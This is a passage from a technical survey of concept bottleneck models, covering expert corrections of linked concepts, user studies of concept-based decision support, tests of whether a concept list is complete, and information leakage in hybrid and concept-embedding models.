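Suppose the logits are −0.5 for "mainly yellow" and −0.2 for "yellow crown". The first has a variance of 4, and their covariance is 3. If a user says that the bird is mainly yellow and the model raises that logit to 2.5, the logit for "yellow crown" rises by (3/4) × 3 = 2.25, to 2.05. The probability of a yellow crown then rises from 0.45 to 0.89.

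Setting the corrected logit to a percentile can make such a link shift the other concept in the wrong direction. If the logit for "mainly yellow" was already 3.5 and the 95th percentile is 2.5, a user who confirms the colour lowers the logit by 1. The logit for "yellow crown" then falls by 0.75, and its probability drops from 0.45 to 0.28, even though the user has just given evidence for a yellow crown. Vandenhirtz and colleagues therefore require the corrected logit to move in the direction the user indicated, and they limit the move to the model's 99% confidence region. For a single concept, this means a shift of about 2.6 standard deviations. The corrected logit only updates the other concepts, because the label predictor receives the user's value as 0 or 1.

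Their plots show accuracy rising faster with each correction than in an ordinary hard CBM or a CEM, particularly over the first few corrections. An earlier design, which links concepts by predicting them one after another, took about 15 times as long to run on test images and matched the new model's accuracy only when the expert corrected nearly every concept. Before any correction, accuracy on the birds was 69.9%, compared with 67.7% for the hard CBM, so linking the concepts did not reduce it. The drawback is the size of the covariance matrix, which has 6,328 distinct entries for 112 concepts. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that the model must predict this matrix as well as the concepts.

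When concepts are linked, correcting one also updates the others, which saves work if the image follows the usual pattern, as a typical yellow warbler does. If a bird has a yellow body and a dark crown, correcting the body colour can make the crown score wrong, and the user may not notice because she didn't change that score herself. The updated score also depends less on the crown in the photograph, so in one respect it matches the human concept "yellow crown" less closely, even if it is more often correct.

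### When the correction is wrong

Real users make mistakes, and a linked model passes each mistake on to related concepts. Vandenhirtz and colleagues acknowledge that their method accounts for the model's uncertainty but not the user's. Koh and colleagues caution that their bird results are optimistic because they assume that the expert never misidentifies an attribute and that every bird looks typical of its species.

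Even the simulated expert can be wrong if the experimenters treat "not visible" as "absent". Koh and colleagues set the corrected value to 0 when a bird part was hidden, so that the expert would not supply details that nobody could see. *A Closer Look* tested this practice on photographs for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly, so corrections should have changed nothing. Instead, the species error rose with each correction, to more than seven times its initial value. A black tern still has black wings when they are out of view, so setting that concept to 0 pushes the model towards another species. The paper advises against correcting concepts that are not visible.

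An accurate correction can also make the species prediction worse. A few black terns have white underparts, but the majority vote labels their underparts black. For these birds, *A Closer Look* found that a correction reduces the species error only if it changes the colour to black, so a user who correctly enters "white" moves the model away from the right species.

### Tests with people

Few studies have measured whether people make better decisions with a CBM. In a 2025 study, Furby and colleagues had laypeople use a CBM for a task based on blackjack. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) says the results provided some evidence that changing concepts helps, especially when the model is often wrong. But Furby's study had only 13 people per condition, and they had to set yes-or-no concepts with a continuous slider.

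Furby and colleagues also tested people with dermatology expertise on a realistic image-classification task. That study is closer to clinical use, but it had no condition in which participants worked without support, saw only the predicted label, or saw concepts they could not change. Its results therefore cannot separate the effect of correcting concepts from the effect of having any help from a model.

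Bogani and colleagues ran two larger studies online. In the final samples, 363 people in one study judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and 342 in the other decided whether photographs showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. Each person classified ten items without feedback, and the experimenters chose the items so that the model was right about eight of them. They assigned each participant to one of four levels of support: none, the model's predicted class, the class with the detected concepts, or the class with concepts that the participant could change.

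The models used only six concepts, compared with 112 in the bird CBMs in most simulations. Bogani and colleagues wanted to limit the mental effort, and they cite a 2023 study by Ramaswamy and colleagues as evidence that people may find a large number of concepts impractical. The email concepts included "time pressure" and "reply request", which are partly a matter of judgment. The sparrow concepts were visible features such as "striped chest" and "white throat". Each concept appeared as a box, coloured blue if the model had detected the concept and grey if not. Participants who could change concepts clicked a box to switch it and saw the model's updated classification.

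| Support | Accuracy, emails | Accuracy, sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted class | 81% | 79% |
| Predicted class and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Predicted class and concepts that users could change | 83% | 83% |

All three kinds of support improved accuracy on the emails, with no significant differences among them. On the sparrows, people who saw concepts did significantly better than people without support, whether or not they could change the concepts. People who saw only the predicted class did not do significantly better than people without support, but neither group with concepts did significantly better than the group that saw only the class. Someone who always accepted the model's classification would have been right 80% of the time, only about three percentage points below the best groups.

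Seeing the model's concepts may have helped people recognise its mistakes about emails. When the model misclassified an email, people who saw its concepts but could not change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the class. The evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.047 after correction for multiple comparisons), and there was no significant difference for the sparrows.

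The next table describes the participants who could change concepts.

| Behaviour | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong concepts that participants changed | 22% | 33% |
| Right concepts that participants changed | 9% | 5% |
| Participants who never changed a concept | 36% | 35% |
| Accuracy on items where they changed a concept | 82% | 88% |
| Accuracy on items where they changed nothing | 83% | 79% |

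People were right about the sparrows more often when they had changed something (88% versus 79%), but making changes made no significant difference on the emails. However, participants chose which photographs to work on and may have picked those where the mistake was easy to see.

Leaving out the people who never changed a concept raises this group's accuracy on sparrows to 86%, just significantly higher than the 79% accuracy of people who saw only the class (p = 0.049). Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining participants may have been more motivated. They doubt that this fully explains the result, because the same exclusion made no comparable difference for the emails. This argument is not decisive, since motivation may matter more in an unfamiliar task. Comparing everyone assigned to each kind of support is more reliable, and it shows no significant advantage for changeable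 concepts over the class alone.

The sparrow study's conditions were also favourable. Bogani and colleagues picked photographs that clearly show all six features and checked the concept labels by hand. They excluded 38% of recruits, mostly for failing attention checks.

Showing people wrong concepts can make them distrust a correct classification. In an exploratory analysis of the sparrow data, people who could not change the concepts were less likely to accept a correct classification when more of the concepts were wrong, while people who could change them showed no such tendency. The effect was small, and no photograph had more than two wrong concepts. In both studies, when asked whether the model could outperform a novice, people who had changed concepts rated it lower than people who saw only the class.

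The rates in the table allow a rough estimate of when people's changes make the concepts more accurate. On the sparrows, participants changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. If a share *e* of the concepts is wrong, the changes correct more concepts than they spoil only when 0.33*e* > 0.05(1 − *e*), that is, when *e* exceeds about 13%. For the emails, the threshold is about 29%. The bird CBMs of 2020 got only about 3% of their concepts wrong. If people treated such a model the same way, they would remove about one percentage point of error and add nearly five, leaving about 7% of the concepts wrong.

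This estimate is probably too pessimistic about deliberate corrections. The researchers invited participants to change concepts just to see whether the classification would change, so some changes to correct concepts were experiments rather than mistakes. The email labels are also open to dispute. Two of the researchers labelled the email concepts independently and agreed on only 74%, compared with 90% for the sparrows. Trained radiologists might make fewer mistakes than online participants. Still, the more accurate a model's concepts are, the more careful its users have to be for their corrections to help.

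## Finding out whether the concept set is incomplete

Correcting every concept does not help if the answer depends on something missing from the concept set. In the tests on skin-disease images, about 29% of the answers were still wrong after the simulated expert supplied the correct value of every concept. A missing concept could explain this, but so could a label predictor that makes poor use of the concepts it receives. A builder needs to know the cause, because adding concepts fixes only the first problem.

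*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that most real concept lists are incomplete, partly because labels are expensive. Forest and colleagues add that concepts must be high-level enough for people to understand, which also limits how many there are and how much they can express.

### What completeness means

Espinosa Zarlenga writes the condition for completeness, that the input adds nothing about the answer once we know the true concepts, as

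*I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*) ≈ 0,

where *Y* is the answer, *X* the input and *C* the true concepts. Makonnen and colleagues measured leakage in the same way, with the concept scores in place of the input.

Knees like A and B in the worked example have the same three concept labels but grades of 2 and 3. If both kinds are equally common, the concepts leave 1 bit of uncertainty about the grade. The X-ray removes that bit because it shows the size of the spur, so the concept list is incomplete. If instead the grades differed only because radiologists disagree, and nothing in the X-ray predicted which grade they would give, the concepts would still leave 1 bit of uncertainty, but the X-ray would not reduce it. The list would then be complete, even though no predictor could do better than guess between the two grades.

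Completeness also depends on the task. Espinosa Zarlenga gives the example of "scales", which a model needs to classify an animal as a reptile. A concept set without "scales" could still be complete for telling zebras from horses.

### A completeness score

In *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) defined a completeness score for concepts found in a trained network. They point out that ten concepts can all have high TCAV scores and still explain little of what the network does.

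To compute the score, they split the network at one layer. The first part turns an image into activations, and the second part, *h*, turns the activations into an answer. Each concept is a direction in the space of activations. For each part of the image, they measure how far the activations point in each concept's direction, set values below a threshold to zero and rescale the rest. A small network *g*, with two layers and 500 hidden units, then tries to rebuild the activations from these concept scores, and *h* computes an answer from the result. They train only *g*. The completeness score is

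η = (accuracy with rebuilt activations − *a*) / (accuracy of the original network − *a*),

where *a* is the accuracy of random guessing. With four equally common classes, guessing is right 25% of the time. If the original network is right 85% of the time and the rebuilt activations give 70%, the score is 45/60 = 0.75.

Reusing *h* ties the score to the network under study and avoids training a new one, but fitting *g* can still take a long time. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) shows that no fitting is needed when there is a single yes-or-no concept and the network gives a yes-or-no answer. The best strategy is to predict the answer the network gives most often for inputs with the concept, and likewise for inputs without it. Suppose half of the inputs have the concept, and the network answers "yes" for 90% of these and for 30% of the others. The best strategy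 then predicts "yes" for inputs with the concept and "no" for the others, which matches the network 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 80% of the time.

Yeh and colleagues also describe a version that needs no trained network. It measures how well the concepts predict the dataset's labels, so the score becomes (accuracy − *a*)/(1 − *a*).

A set of relevant concepts can still score 0. In an example by Yeh and colleagues, each concept is independently present half the time, and the answer depends on whether an odd number of concepts is present. Someone who knows all but one of them can still only guess, so the score is 0, and adding the last concept raises it to 1. A builder who added concepts one at a time would see no improvement until the list was complete.

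A high score can also be misleading. Yeh and colleagues note that a set may score highly without making sense to people, which may mean that the network relies on something hard to explain. η could also be inflated because *g* receives continuous concept scores instead of true labels. These scores can preserve much of the network's activations, as in the CBMs with random words as concepts. A builder with concept labels can avoid this by using them in the version for datasets.

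### Withholding one concept out of three

The experiment in which Mahinpei and colleagues withheld one of three concepts is simple enough to work out what the other two can achieve. Each input starts as three independent random numbers, and a concept is present if its number is positive. The model receives seven quantities computed from these numbers, such as *w* + sin *w* for each number *w*. The answer is "yes" if at least two concepts are present. Someone who knows the true values of two concepts is in one of three situations:

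| Known concepts | Share of inputs | Chance that the answer is "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Both present | 1/4 | 1 |
| One present | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Neither present | 1/4 | 0 |

She knows the answer for half of the inputs and has to guess for the other half, so her accuracy is at most 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%. Mahinpei and colleagues give a looser upper bound of about 83%, but their network reached 75% with the two true concepts.

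The AUC is the chance that a random "yes" input gets a higher score than a random "no" input, with ties counting half. Half of the "yes" inputs have both known concepts and half have one, while half of the "no" inputs have one and half have neither. Two inputs tie only when each has exactly one known concept, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise the "yes" input scores higher. The best possible AUC is therefore 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 0.875. The completeness score for the dataset is (0.75 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.5.

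The jointly trained CBM exceeded this limit, with an AUC of 0.999, because its two scores leaked information about the withheld concept. Each predicted that concept with an AUC of about 0.75. The baseline for comparison is 0.63 to 0.67, the AUC with which each score in a CBM with all three concepts predicted the other concepts, rather than 0.5, because some leakage occurred even in that model. The two scores also predicted their own concepts slightly less well, with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.98 instead of over 0.999.

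Mahinpei and colleagues then added a third unit without a label, to see whether it would learn the missing concept. Over repeated runs, it predicted that concept with an AUC of 0.4 ± 0.4, and they concluded that it did not learn the concept consistently. The average may understate what the unit learned, because an AUC near 0 means that the unit represents the concept in reverse, which is as informative as an AUC near 1. If the 0.4 is a standard deviation, most runs must have been near 0 or 1. The labelled scores also predicted the withheld concept less well than before, with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69. The third unit therefore probably encoded some of the missing information, but a user could not know in advance whether a high value meant that the concept was present or absent.

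### Lost accuracy or changed meanings

When a concept is missing, a model that strictly limits what its concept scores can convey becomes less accurate. A more flexible model can stay accurate, but its scores then carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. In the three-concept task, the outcome depended on λ, the weight given to the concept labels in joint training. The CBM's accuracy stayed above 90% when λ was 0.1 or below, but a large λ made it much less accurate than an ordinary network.

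*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* describes similar results for five datasets. The table shows the accuracy of a label predictor trained on true concepts after the experimenters shortened each concept list. With the full lists, its accuracy was at least 99.9%.

| Data | Concepts kept | Accuracy with true concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial numbers | 2 of 3 | 78.6% |
| 2D shapes | 3 of 5 | 74.9% |
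| 3D shapes | 4 of 6 | 65.5% |
| Birds | 22 of 112 | 83.6% |
| Skin lesions | 10 of 18 | 84.0% |

The task with artificial numbers is the one from the three-concept experiment. Accuracy is above 75% because the concepts are correlated in this version, so the two known concepts are more often both present or both absent. When they match, they determine the answer.

CBMs trained on the shortened lists leaked more than CBMs with full lists in 14 of 15 comparisons. They predicted the answer about as accurately as with the full list when λ was low, but became less accurate when it was high.

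Espinosa Zarlenga plotted the accuracy of bird CBMs against the number of concepts used in training. Removing concepts reduced accuracy more in models that limit leakage, such as independently trained CBMs. With 22 attributes, an independent CBM identified 47.6% of the birds. Koh and colleagues' independent CBM had reached 76% with all 112, though it used a different image network. By contrast, concept embedding models (CEMs) keep essentially the same accuracy on the birds with up to 90% of the attributes removed, according to *Leakage and Interpretability*. This suggests that their species predictions depend little on which attributes are included.

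Missing information explains only part of the independent model's low accuracy. The true values of 22 attributes are enough to identify 83.6% of the birds, so the missing attributes account for about 16 percentage points of the loss. The remaining 36 points come mainly from misreading the photographs, compared with 24 points for the model with 112 attributes. These figures are rough because the two studies used different label predictors. The loss from misreading is probably larger with 22 attributes because a shorter list has less redundancy, so a single misread attribute more often makes one species' description match another's.

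### Comparing predictors to find the cause

A builder who has concept labels can look for the cause by training four predictors of the same answer. One receives the true concepts, one the encoder's rounded predictions and one its soft scores. The fourth is an unrestricted network that receives the input itself. The differences in their accuracy on held-out data suggest what is wrong:

| Result | Likely meaning |
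|---|---|
| The unrestricted network does better than the true concepts | The list lacks something that the input contains |
| True concepts do better than rounded predictions | The encoder misreads concepts |
| Soft scores do better than rounded predictions | The scores contain leaked information or useful uncertainty |
| Soft scores do better than true concepts | The scores leak information about the answer |

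In the three-concept task, the true concepts gave 75% accuracy, while the soft scores gave over 90% and an unrestricted network reached an AUC of 0.99. Flexible models typically show this pattern when a concept is missing. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest treating a gap between soft and hard concepts as a reason to revise the list. The concepts may be irrelevant to the task, as "is a 4" was for classifying digits as odd or even when the data contained no fours, or experts may need to split them into finer ones.

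Errors in reading concepts can cause many wrong predictions even if the concept list is complete and the model applies the right rule. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) uses the task of checking a finished Sudoku board, with one concept for each of the 27 rows, columns and blocks. A board is valid only if all 27 are correct. If the encoder misreads each concept 1% of the time, independently of the others, the model rejects 1 − 0.99²⁷ ≈ 24% of valid boards.

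A CBM can therefore be less accurate than an ordinary network even if its concept list is complete. CBMs with machine-made concept labels usually do worse than ordinary networks, and Espinosa Zarlenga infers from this that their concept lists are incomplete. They may well be, but the labelling model's errors could also cause the gap.

Comparison with an unrestricted network can also miss an incomplete concept set. On the bird data, the true values of 22 attributes give 83.6% accuracy, while Koh and colleagues' standard network reached 82.5%. The comparison would suggest that 22 attributes are enough, even though adding the other 90 would identify the remaining birds. It misleads because the network has to work from the photograph and can misread it, while the true labels contain no such errors.

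A test closer to the formal definition is to give a network both the input and the true concepts, and check whether it does better than a predictor given only the true concepts. One of Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments comes close to this. A CBM with a side channel from the photograph received the true values of some of the 22 attributes, and it identified more birds than an independent CBM that received all of them. The photographs must therefore contain useful information that the 22 attributes lack.

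All these comparisons depend on how people labelled the concepts. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* treats the full list of 112 bird attributes as complete. This holds for the majority-vote labels, but the labels workers gave to individual photographs identify the species far less reliably.

### A label predictor of the wrong form

*Leakage and Interpretability* warns that an unsuitable label predictor lowers accuracy and increases leakage, just as a missing concept does. Suppose the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present, and all four combinations are equally common. A linear predictor can get at most three of the four right, so its accuracy is at most 75% even when it is given the true values of both concepts. The maximum accuracy is also 75% in the three-concept task with one concept withheld.

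Training a more flexible predictor distinguishes the two cases. It can reach 100% when both relevant concepts are on the list, but it stays at 75% when one of three is missing. The paper therefore advises training several predictors on the true concepts, starting with a linear one. In its experiments with non-linear rules, a linear predictor given all the true concepts reached only 80.7% on the 2D shapes and 85.9% on the 3D shapes. If a flexible predictor does much better than a linear one, the builder should change the label predictor before adding concepts. If even very flexible predictors do badly, the list is probably incomplete.

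When there are only a few yes-or-no concepts, a simple table can replace the flexible predictor. The builder lists every combination of concepts and records the most common answer for each. No predictor that uses only those concepts can do better on the same data. The table becomes impractical for long lists, because most combinations appear too rarely for the builder to estimate their most common answer. A flexible predictor can fail for the same reason, which would make a complete list look incomplete.

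Such a diagnosis is hard to check on real data because nobody knows the true rule. Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed the datasets in 123 papers on CBMs and concluded that it is unclear whether their concept sets are complete. They built an artificial dataset of robot pictures, in which each robot belongs to one of two types. Nine body parts describe each robot, and the experimenter chooses the rule that determines its type from them. The robots are also available as tables of true concept values, which eliminates errors in reading concepts from the pictures. An experimenter can therefore leave out one relevant body part and measure the effect of that alone.

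### When the input lacks the information too

*Leakage and Interpretability* gives a medical example of an incomplete concept set. A model recommends cancer treatments from a local biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade, which describes how aggressive it looks under a microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread to other parts of the body (metastases), but the biopsy concepts do not record this. The paper warns that the model may learn to encode information about metastases in its concept scores. A doctor who corrected the tumour grade could then unknowingly change that information too, and so change the recommended treatment.

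This can happen only if the biopsy contains some clue to the metastases, such as a tissue pattern that is more common in cancers that have spread. An unrestricted network could use the same clue, so comparing that network with a predictor trained on the true concepts might reveal that the concept set is incomplete.

If the biopsy contains no such clue, the model cannot encode the metastases. An unrestricted network then has no advantage over the true concepts, and the input adds no information to the concept list, so the list counts as complete under the formal definition. The recommendations would still be wrong for many patients whose cancer has spread. More biopsy concepts would not help, so the builder would need other data, such as a body scan. An oncologist could point this out before anyone trained a model.

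## Making up for missing concepts

If a model's concept list lacks something that the X-ray shows, the builder can try to name the missing feature and add it. If nobody can name it, or if labelling it costs too much, the builder can pass the information to the label predictor without naming it. That makes the model more accurate but leaves part of each prediction unexplained. Otherwise, the builder can accept lower accuracy or use a different kind of model. Two papers published in 2026 give nearly opposite advice about this choice.

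### Naming what is missing

Kalampalikis and colleagues give an example of an incomplete list of concepts using Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, shoes and bags in ten equally common classes. Their shorter list has eight concepts, six of which connect directly to the classes. "Tops" covers T-shirts, pullovers and shirts, so someone who knows only that a picture shows a top has to guess among three classes. They can get one class right for each of the six concepts, or six classes out of ten, so their accuracy is at most 60%. Adding three concepts for seasons raises the limit to 100%.

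However, a picture of a pullover does not show a season, so the encoder can only infer the season from the kind of garment, much as a bird model infers hidden plumage from the species. Adding a concept helps explain the answer only if the encoder can detect the concept without first predicting the answer.

If experts cannot say what is missing, a builder can search for it. Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Explain via Any Concept*, look for missing concepts in the weights of a trained classifier. They train an image network on the birds and pull its features towards those of CLIP, so that photographs and phrases have comparable vectors. The classifier has a weight vector *v*_c for each species *c*. They approximate this vector by a weighted sum of CLIP's vectors *t*ᵢ for the phrases on a user's list:

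*v*_c = Σᵢ α_cᵢ *t*ᵢ + *R*_c.

The remainder *R*_c is what the list does not account for. A search then picks, from a large pool of other phrases, the one whose vector lies closest to the line through *R*_c, subtracts the best multiple of that vector from *R*_c, and repeats until little is left.

For the yellow-breasted chat, a bird, the first phrases the search returned included "tree" and "melodious song". Tan and colleagues suggest that such results could inspire experts. "Tree" may be a useful warning that the classifier relies on the background. But photographs don't record sound, so CLIP's vector for "melodious song" probably only happens to point in a useful direction.

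Longer lists did restore accuracy. With a random 5% of a pool of 10,000 phrases, the rebuilt classifier identified 44.1% of the birds. With 10% it identified 80.3%, and with 20%, 82.9%, close to the original classifier's 83.3%. But 10% of the pool is 1,000 phrases, almost as many as the 1,024 entries in each CLIP vector. With that many, even meaningless phrases might do nearly as well, like the random words that Tapli and colleagues tested, so the higher accuracy may not mean that the list was becoming complete.

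### Adding a side channel

A hybrid CBM passes some unlabelled numbers to the label predictor along with the concept scores. Forest and colleagues explain that the concept loss applies only to the concept scores, so the task alone determines what the unlabelled numbers represent. The unit Mahinpei and colleagues added to their three-concept model was a side channel of this kind.

Post-hoc CBM has a variant with a residual, in which a second classifier works directly on the backbone's features and its output is added to that of the concept-based classifier. Tan and colleagues list its accuracy on the birds as 61.0%, compared with 58.8% without the residual. The gain may be small because the backbone itself was not much more accurate. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez combined a side channel with hard concepts. Their model also predicts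 the concepts one after another, so each prediction can depend on earlier ones.

The Fashion-MNIST results show what a side channel can recover. Kalampalikis and colleagues propose the CREAM model. The autoregressive CBM, used here without a side channel, is by Havasi and colleagues.

| Model | Accuracy, 8 concepts | Accuracy, 11 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier given the true concepts | 60.0% | 100% |
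| Autoregressive CBM, hard concepts | 52.3% | 90.7% |
| Ordinary CBM, soft concepts | 91.2% | 92.0% |
| CREAM without side channel | 57.1% | 92.3% |
| CREAM with side channel | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| Network without concepts | 92.7% | 92.7% |

With eight concepts, the ordinary CBM is 31 points more accurate than the true concepts allow, so its concept scores must leak extra information. Correcting the concepts overwrites that information. As Kalampalikis and colleagues corrected more of them, the model's accuracy fell to about 60%. CREAM without a side channel stays below the limit set by the true concepts, mainly because each class can depend only on concepts that a person has linked to it. When CREAM has a side channel, the channel carries the missing information, and correcting concepts doesn't change it.

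A side channel can also make the concepts irrelevant, since the whole task may be easier to learn through it. To prevent this, CREAM randomly switches off the entire side channel during training, with probability *p*. In those steps, the label predictor must use the concepts alone.

To measure how far predictions rest on the concepts, Kalampalikis and colleagues define concept channel importance (CCI). They treat the concepts and the side channel as two contributors who share the credit for reducing the model's prediction loss. The concepts' credit φ_c is the average of what they contribute alone and what they add to the side channel. The side channel's credit φ_s works the same way, and

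CCI = φ_c / (φ_c + φ_s).

Suppose the concepts alone reduce the loss by 1.0, the side channel alone by 1.6, and both together by 2.0. Adding the concepts to the side channel reduces the loss by a further 0.4, so φ_c is (1.0 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7. Adding the side channel to the concepts reduces it by a further 1.0, so φ_s is (1.6 + 1.0)/2 = 1.3. CCI is therefore 0.35, which is below the minimum of 0.5 that Kalampalikis and colleagues recommend.

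On the birds, CREAM's accuracy hardly changed until more than 55% of the concepts were removed, but CCI fell with every removal. With *p* = 0.1, CCI dropped below 0.5 once about 40% of the concepts were gone, while with *p* = 0.8 it stayed above 0.5 with only about a tenth left. In a test on Fashion-MNIST, models with a higher CCI also gained more from corrections.

CCI is an average over many predictions, so it can hide the cases that matter most. With the eight-concept list, CREAM may use concepts to recognise a top, but only the side channel can distinguish a T-shirt from a shirt. The concepts then can't explain why the model chose "shirt" rather than "T-shirt", however high the CCI. CCI also counts any information that has leaked into the concept scores as part of the concepts' contribution, so a high value doesn't rule out leakage.

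The side channel can still show a builder where to look for new concepts. In CREAM, it has one output per class. The outputs for "T-shirt", "shirt" and "ankle boot" varied a lot between pictures, while those for "trouser" and "dress", which the concepts identify fully, were almost constant. An expert could then concentrate on what distinguishes shirts from T-shirts.

### Two vectors for each concept

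The concept embedding model (CEM), which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes room for extra information inside the concepts. For each concept *i*, the encoder computes two vectors from the image, *c*ᵢ⁺ for "present" and *c*ᵢ⁻ for "absent". A scoring function turns the pair into a probability *p*ᵢ that the concept is present, and the label predictor receives the mixture

*p*ᵢ*c*ᵢ⁺ + (1 − *p*ᵢ)*c*ᵢ⁻.

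Suppose that each vector for knee A from the earlier example has two entries. The encoder computes (1.0, 0.6) for "spur present" and (−1.0, 0.2) for "spur absent", and the probability that the spur is present is 0.9. The mixture is 0.9 × (1.0, 0.6) + 0.1 × (−1.0, 0.2) = (0.80, 0.56). If a radiologist confirms the spur, the probability becomes 1 and the label predictor receives (1.0, 0.6). If she rejects it, the predictor receives (−1.0, 0.2).

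Knee B has a larger spur, and its vector for "present" might be (1.0, 0.9). After the radiologist confirms both spurs, an ordinary CBM can no longer distinguish the knees. The CEM's vectors still contain 0.6 for one knee and 0.9 for the other, so it can grade them differently. A CEM therefore keeps leaked information after a correction that an ordinary CBM would lose.

CEMs are also trained to respond to corrections. At each training step, the true value of a concept has a fixed chance of replacing its predicted probability (25% in Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments). Without this, the label predictor may rely only on what the two vectors have in common.

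### What the vectors contain

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* examines what these vectors contain. The concept loss applies only to the probability, so nothing limits what else the encoder puts into the vectors. Across the CEMs in the study, task accuracy was closely associated with how much the mixed vectors revealed about the answer, but not with concept accuracy. The paper concludes that CEMs succeed largely because of leaked information about the task.

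The vectors also contained information about other concepts, and the amount grew when training gave the concept labels more weight or included more corrections. In ordinary CBMs, more weight on the concept labels usually reduces leakage. The CEMs' probabilities did leak less, as a CBM's scores would, but the label predictor uses the vectors. Measuring leakage only in the probabilities would therefore miss the leakage in the vectors.

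These measurements are less strict than the paper's leakage scores for CBMs because they include the total information in the vectors instead of the excess over the true concepts. Subtracting the value for a yes-or-no label from the value for a vector would be misleading, since estimates of mutual information depend on the number of dimensions. When two concepts are related, some of the total is legitimate. However, such a relationship cannot explain the result for concepts that are unrelated by design, as in the paper's pictures of 2D and 3D shapes.

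Training with corrections can create another form of leakage. When training supplies the true value for a spur, the label predictor receives the vector that matches that value. The encoder can then reduce the loss by putting its best information about the grade into the vector it predicts will match, and less into the other. The paper calls this "alignment leakage" and measures it by how much more the matching vectors reveal about the answer than the non-matching ones. It appeared in two of five datasets, the artificial numbers and the birds, and was stronger when training included more corrections.

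Alignment leakage matters most for the radiologist's what-if question. If a knee has a spur and she asks what the model would predict without it, the CEM switches to the non-matching vector. The grade may change because the spur is gone, but also because this vector contains less information about the rest of the knee. Tests that always enter the true value never switch the model to the non-matching vector, so they cannot reveal the problem. The paper found that even CEMs with severe leakage can respond perfectly well to such corrections.

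### The argument for harmless leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga agrees that these models leak, but denies that this makes them defective. If the concepts lack information that the task needs, a model can be accurate only if the information reaches the label predictor some other way. He calls leakage "benign" if it meets two conditions. Both assume that the representation of each concept splits into a part that a correction changes, *C̄*ᵢ, and a residual, *R*ᵢ. With *Ĉ* for the full representations, *R* for all the residuals together and −*i* for "all concepts except *i*", the conditions are:

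- Sufficiency: *I*(*Y*; *R* | *C*) ≈ *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*)
- Localization: *I*(*Y*; *C̄*ᵢ | *R*ᵢ, *Ĉ*₋ᵢ) ≈ *I*(*Y*; *C*ᵢ | *C*₋ᵢ)

Sufficiency means the residuals supply all the information about the answer that is in the input but missing from the true concepts. Localization means the part a person can correct contributes as much to the answer as the true concept would.

An invented example shows why both conditions are necessary. Two coin tosses decide whether a knee has a spur and whether it has a cyst, and the grade is 2 × spur + cyst. Only the spur is on the concept list, so the list lacks 1 bit of information about the grade. A residual that records the cyst supplies this bit, and the spur still adds its own bit, so both conditions hold. A residual that records the grade itself also supplies the missing bit, but it violates localization. The spur then adds no information because the residual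 already determines the grade, so correcting the spur need not change the prediction.

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss. For each training image, the model runs its label predictor a second time with every listed concept set to its true value, and pays a penalty if the answer is wrong:

*L*_int = average of *L*_Y(*f*(*g*(*x* | *C* := *c*)), *y*).

Here *g*(*x* | *C* := *c*) is the encoder's output after the corrections, including any residual they leave in place. The weight λ_int sets how important this term is. For an ordinary CBM, a very large weight amounts to independent training. Adding the term to a CEM made training about 10% slower.

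He proves that minimising *L*_int leads to sufficiency if the label predictor is flexible enough, but the proof assumes that corrections act on a separate part of the representation. He argues for localization with a conjecture about how networks learn. If training supplies the true value of the spur, the simplest solution is to use that value and take only the remaining information from elsewhere. A network that did not use it would have to store a second copy of the spur in the residual. Networks trained by gradient descent tend to find simple solutions, so he expects them not to store this copy.

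One of his experiments supports this indirectly. He took an ordinary network for the birds, chose 22 of its units and added *L*_int, overwriting these units with the true values of 22 attributes in the second run. Although he used no concept loss to train the units to match the attributes, they learned to predict the ones assigned to them with an average AUC of 0.81, and correcting them made the species predictions more accurate.

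The findings on CEMs count against the conjecture. *Leakage and Interpretability* reports that more training with corrections increased the information each concept's vector held about other concepts, so these networks did store copies. The label predictor may not use the copies, but their presence means localization cannot be assumed.

### The test on 22 bird attributes

Espinosa Zarlenga's main example is a hybrid CBM that classifies bird species. It has 22 of the 112 attributes, chosen as seven whole groups, and 500 unlabelled units, which give it ample room to bypass the concepts. Correcting the model's concepts improved its species predictions when it was trained with *L*_int, but not when it was trained with the ordinary joint loss. He compared the result with an independently trained CBM, which leaks very little.

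| Measure | Independent CBM | Hybrid CBM with *L*_int |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Concept AUC | 93.9% | 93.7% |
| Five most heavily weighted inputs shared with an independent CBM | 4.45 | 4.31 |

For the last row, he listed the five inputs with the largest weights for each species and counted how many appeared on both models' lists. The 4.45 is for two independent CBMs that started from different random values. Without *L*_int, a hybrid CBM shared only 2.01. Since any of the hybrid model's 522 inputs could have had the largest weights, he takes the overlap as a strong sign that it uses the concepts much as the independent model does.

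He found that models responded similarly to corrections on four more tasks, including CIFAR-10 with 143 machine-labelled concepts. On an animal dataset with only 9 of its 85 concepts, *L*_int also made ordinary joint CBMs more accurate than independent ones before any correction. The joint models' accuracy then fell as he corrected concepts, because each correction overwrote a score that also held leaked information. The method therefore works best in designs that store the extra information where corrections cannot overwrite it.

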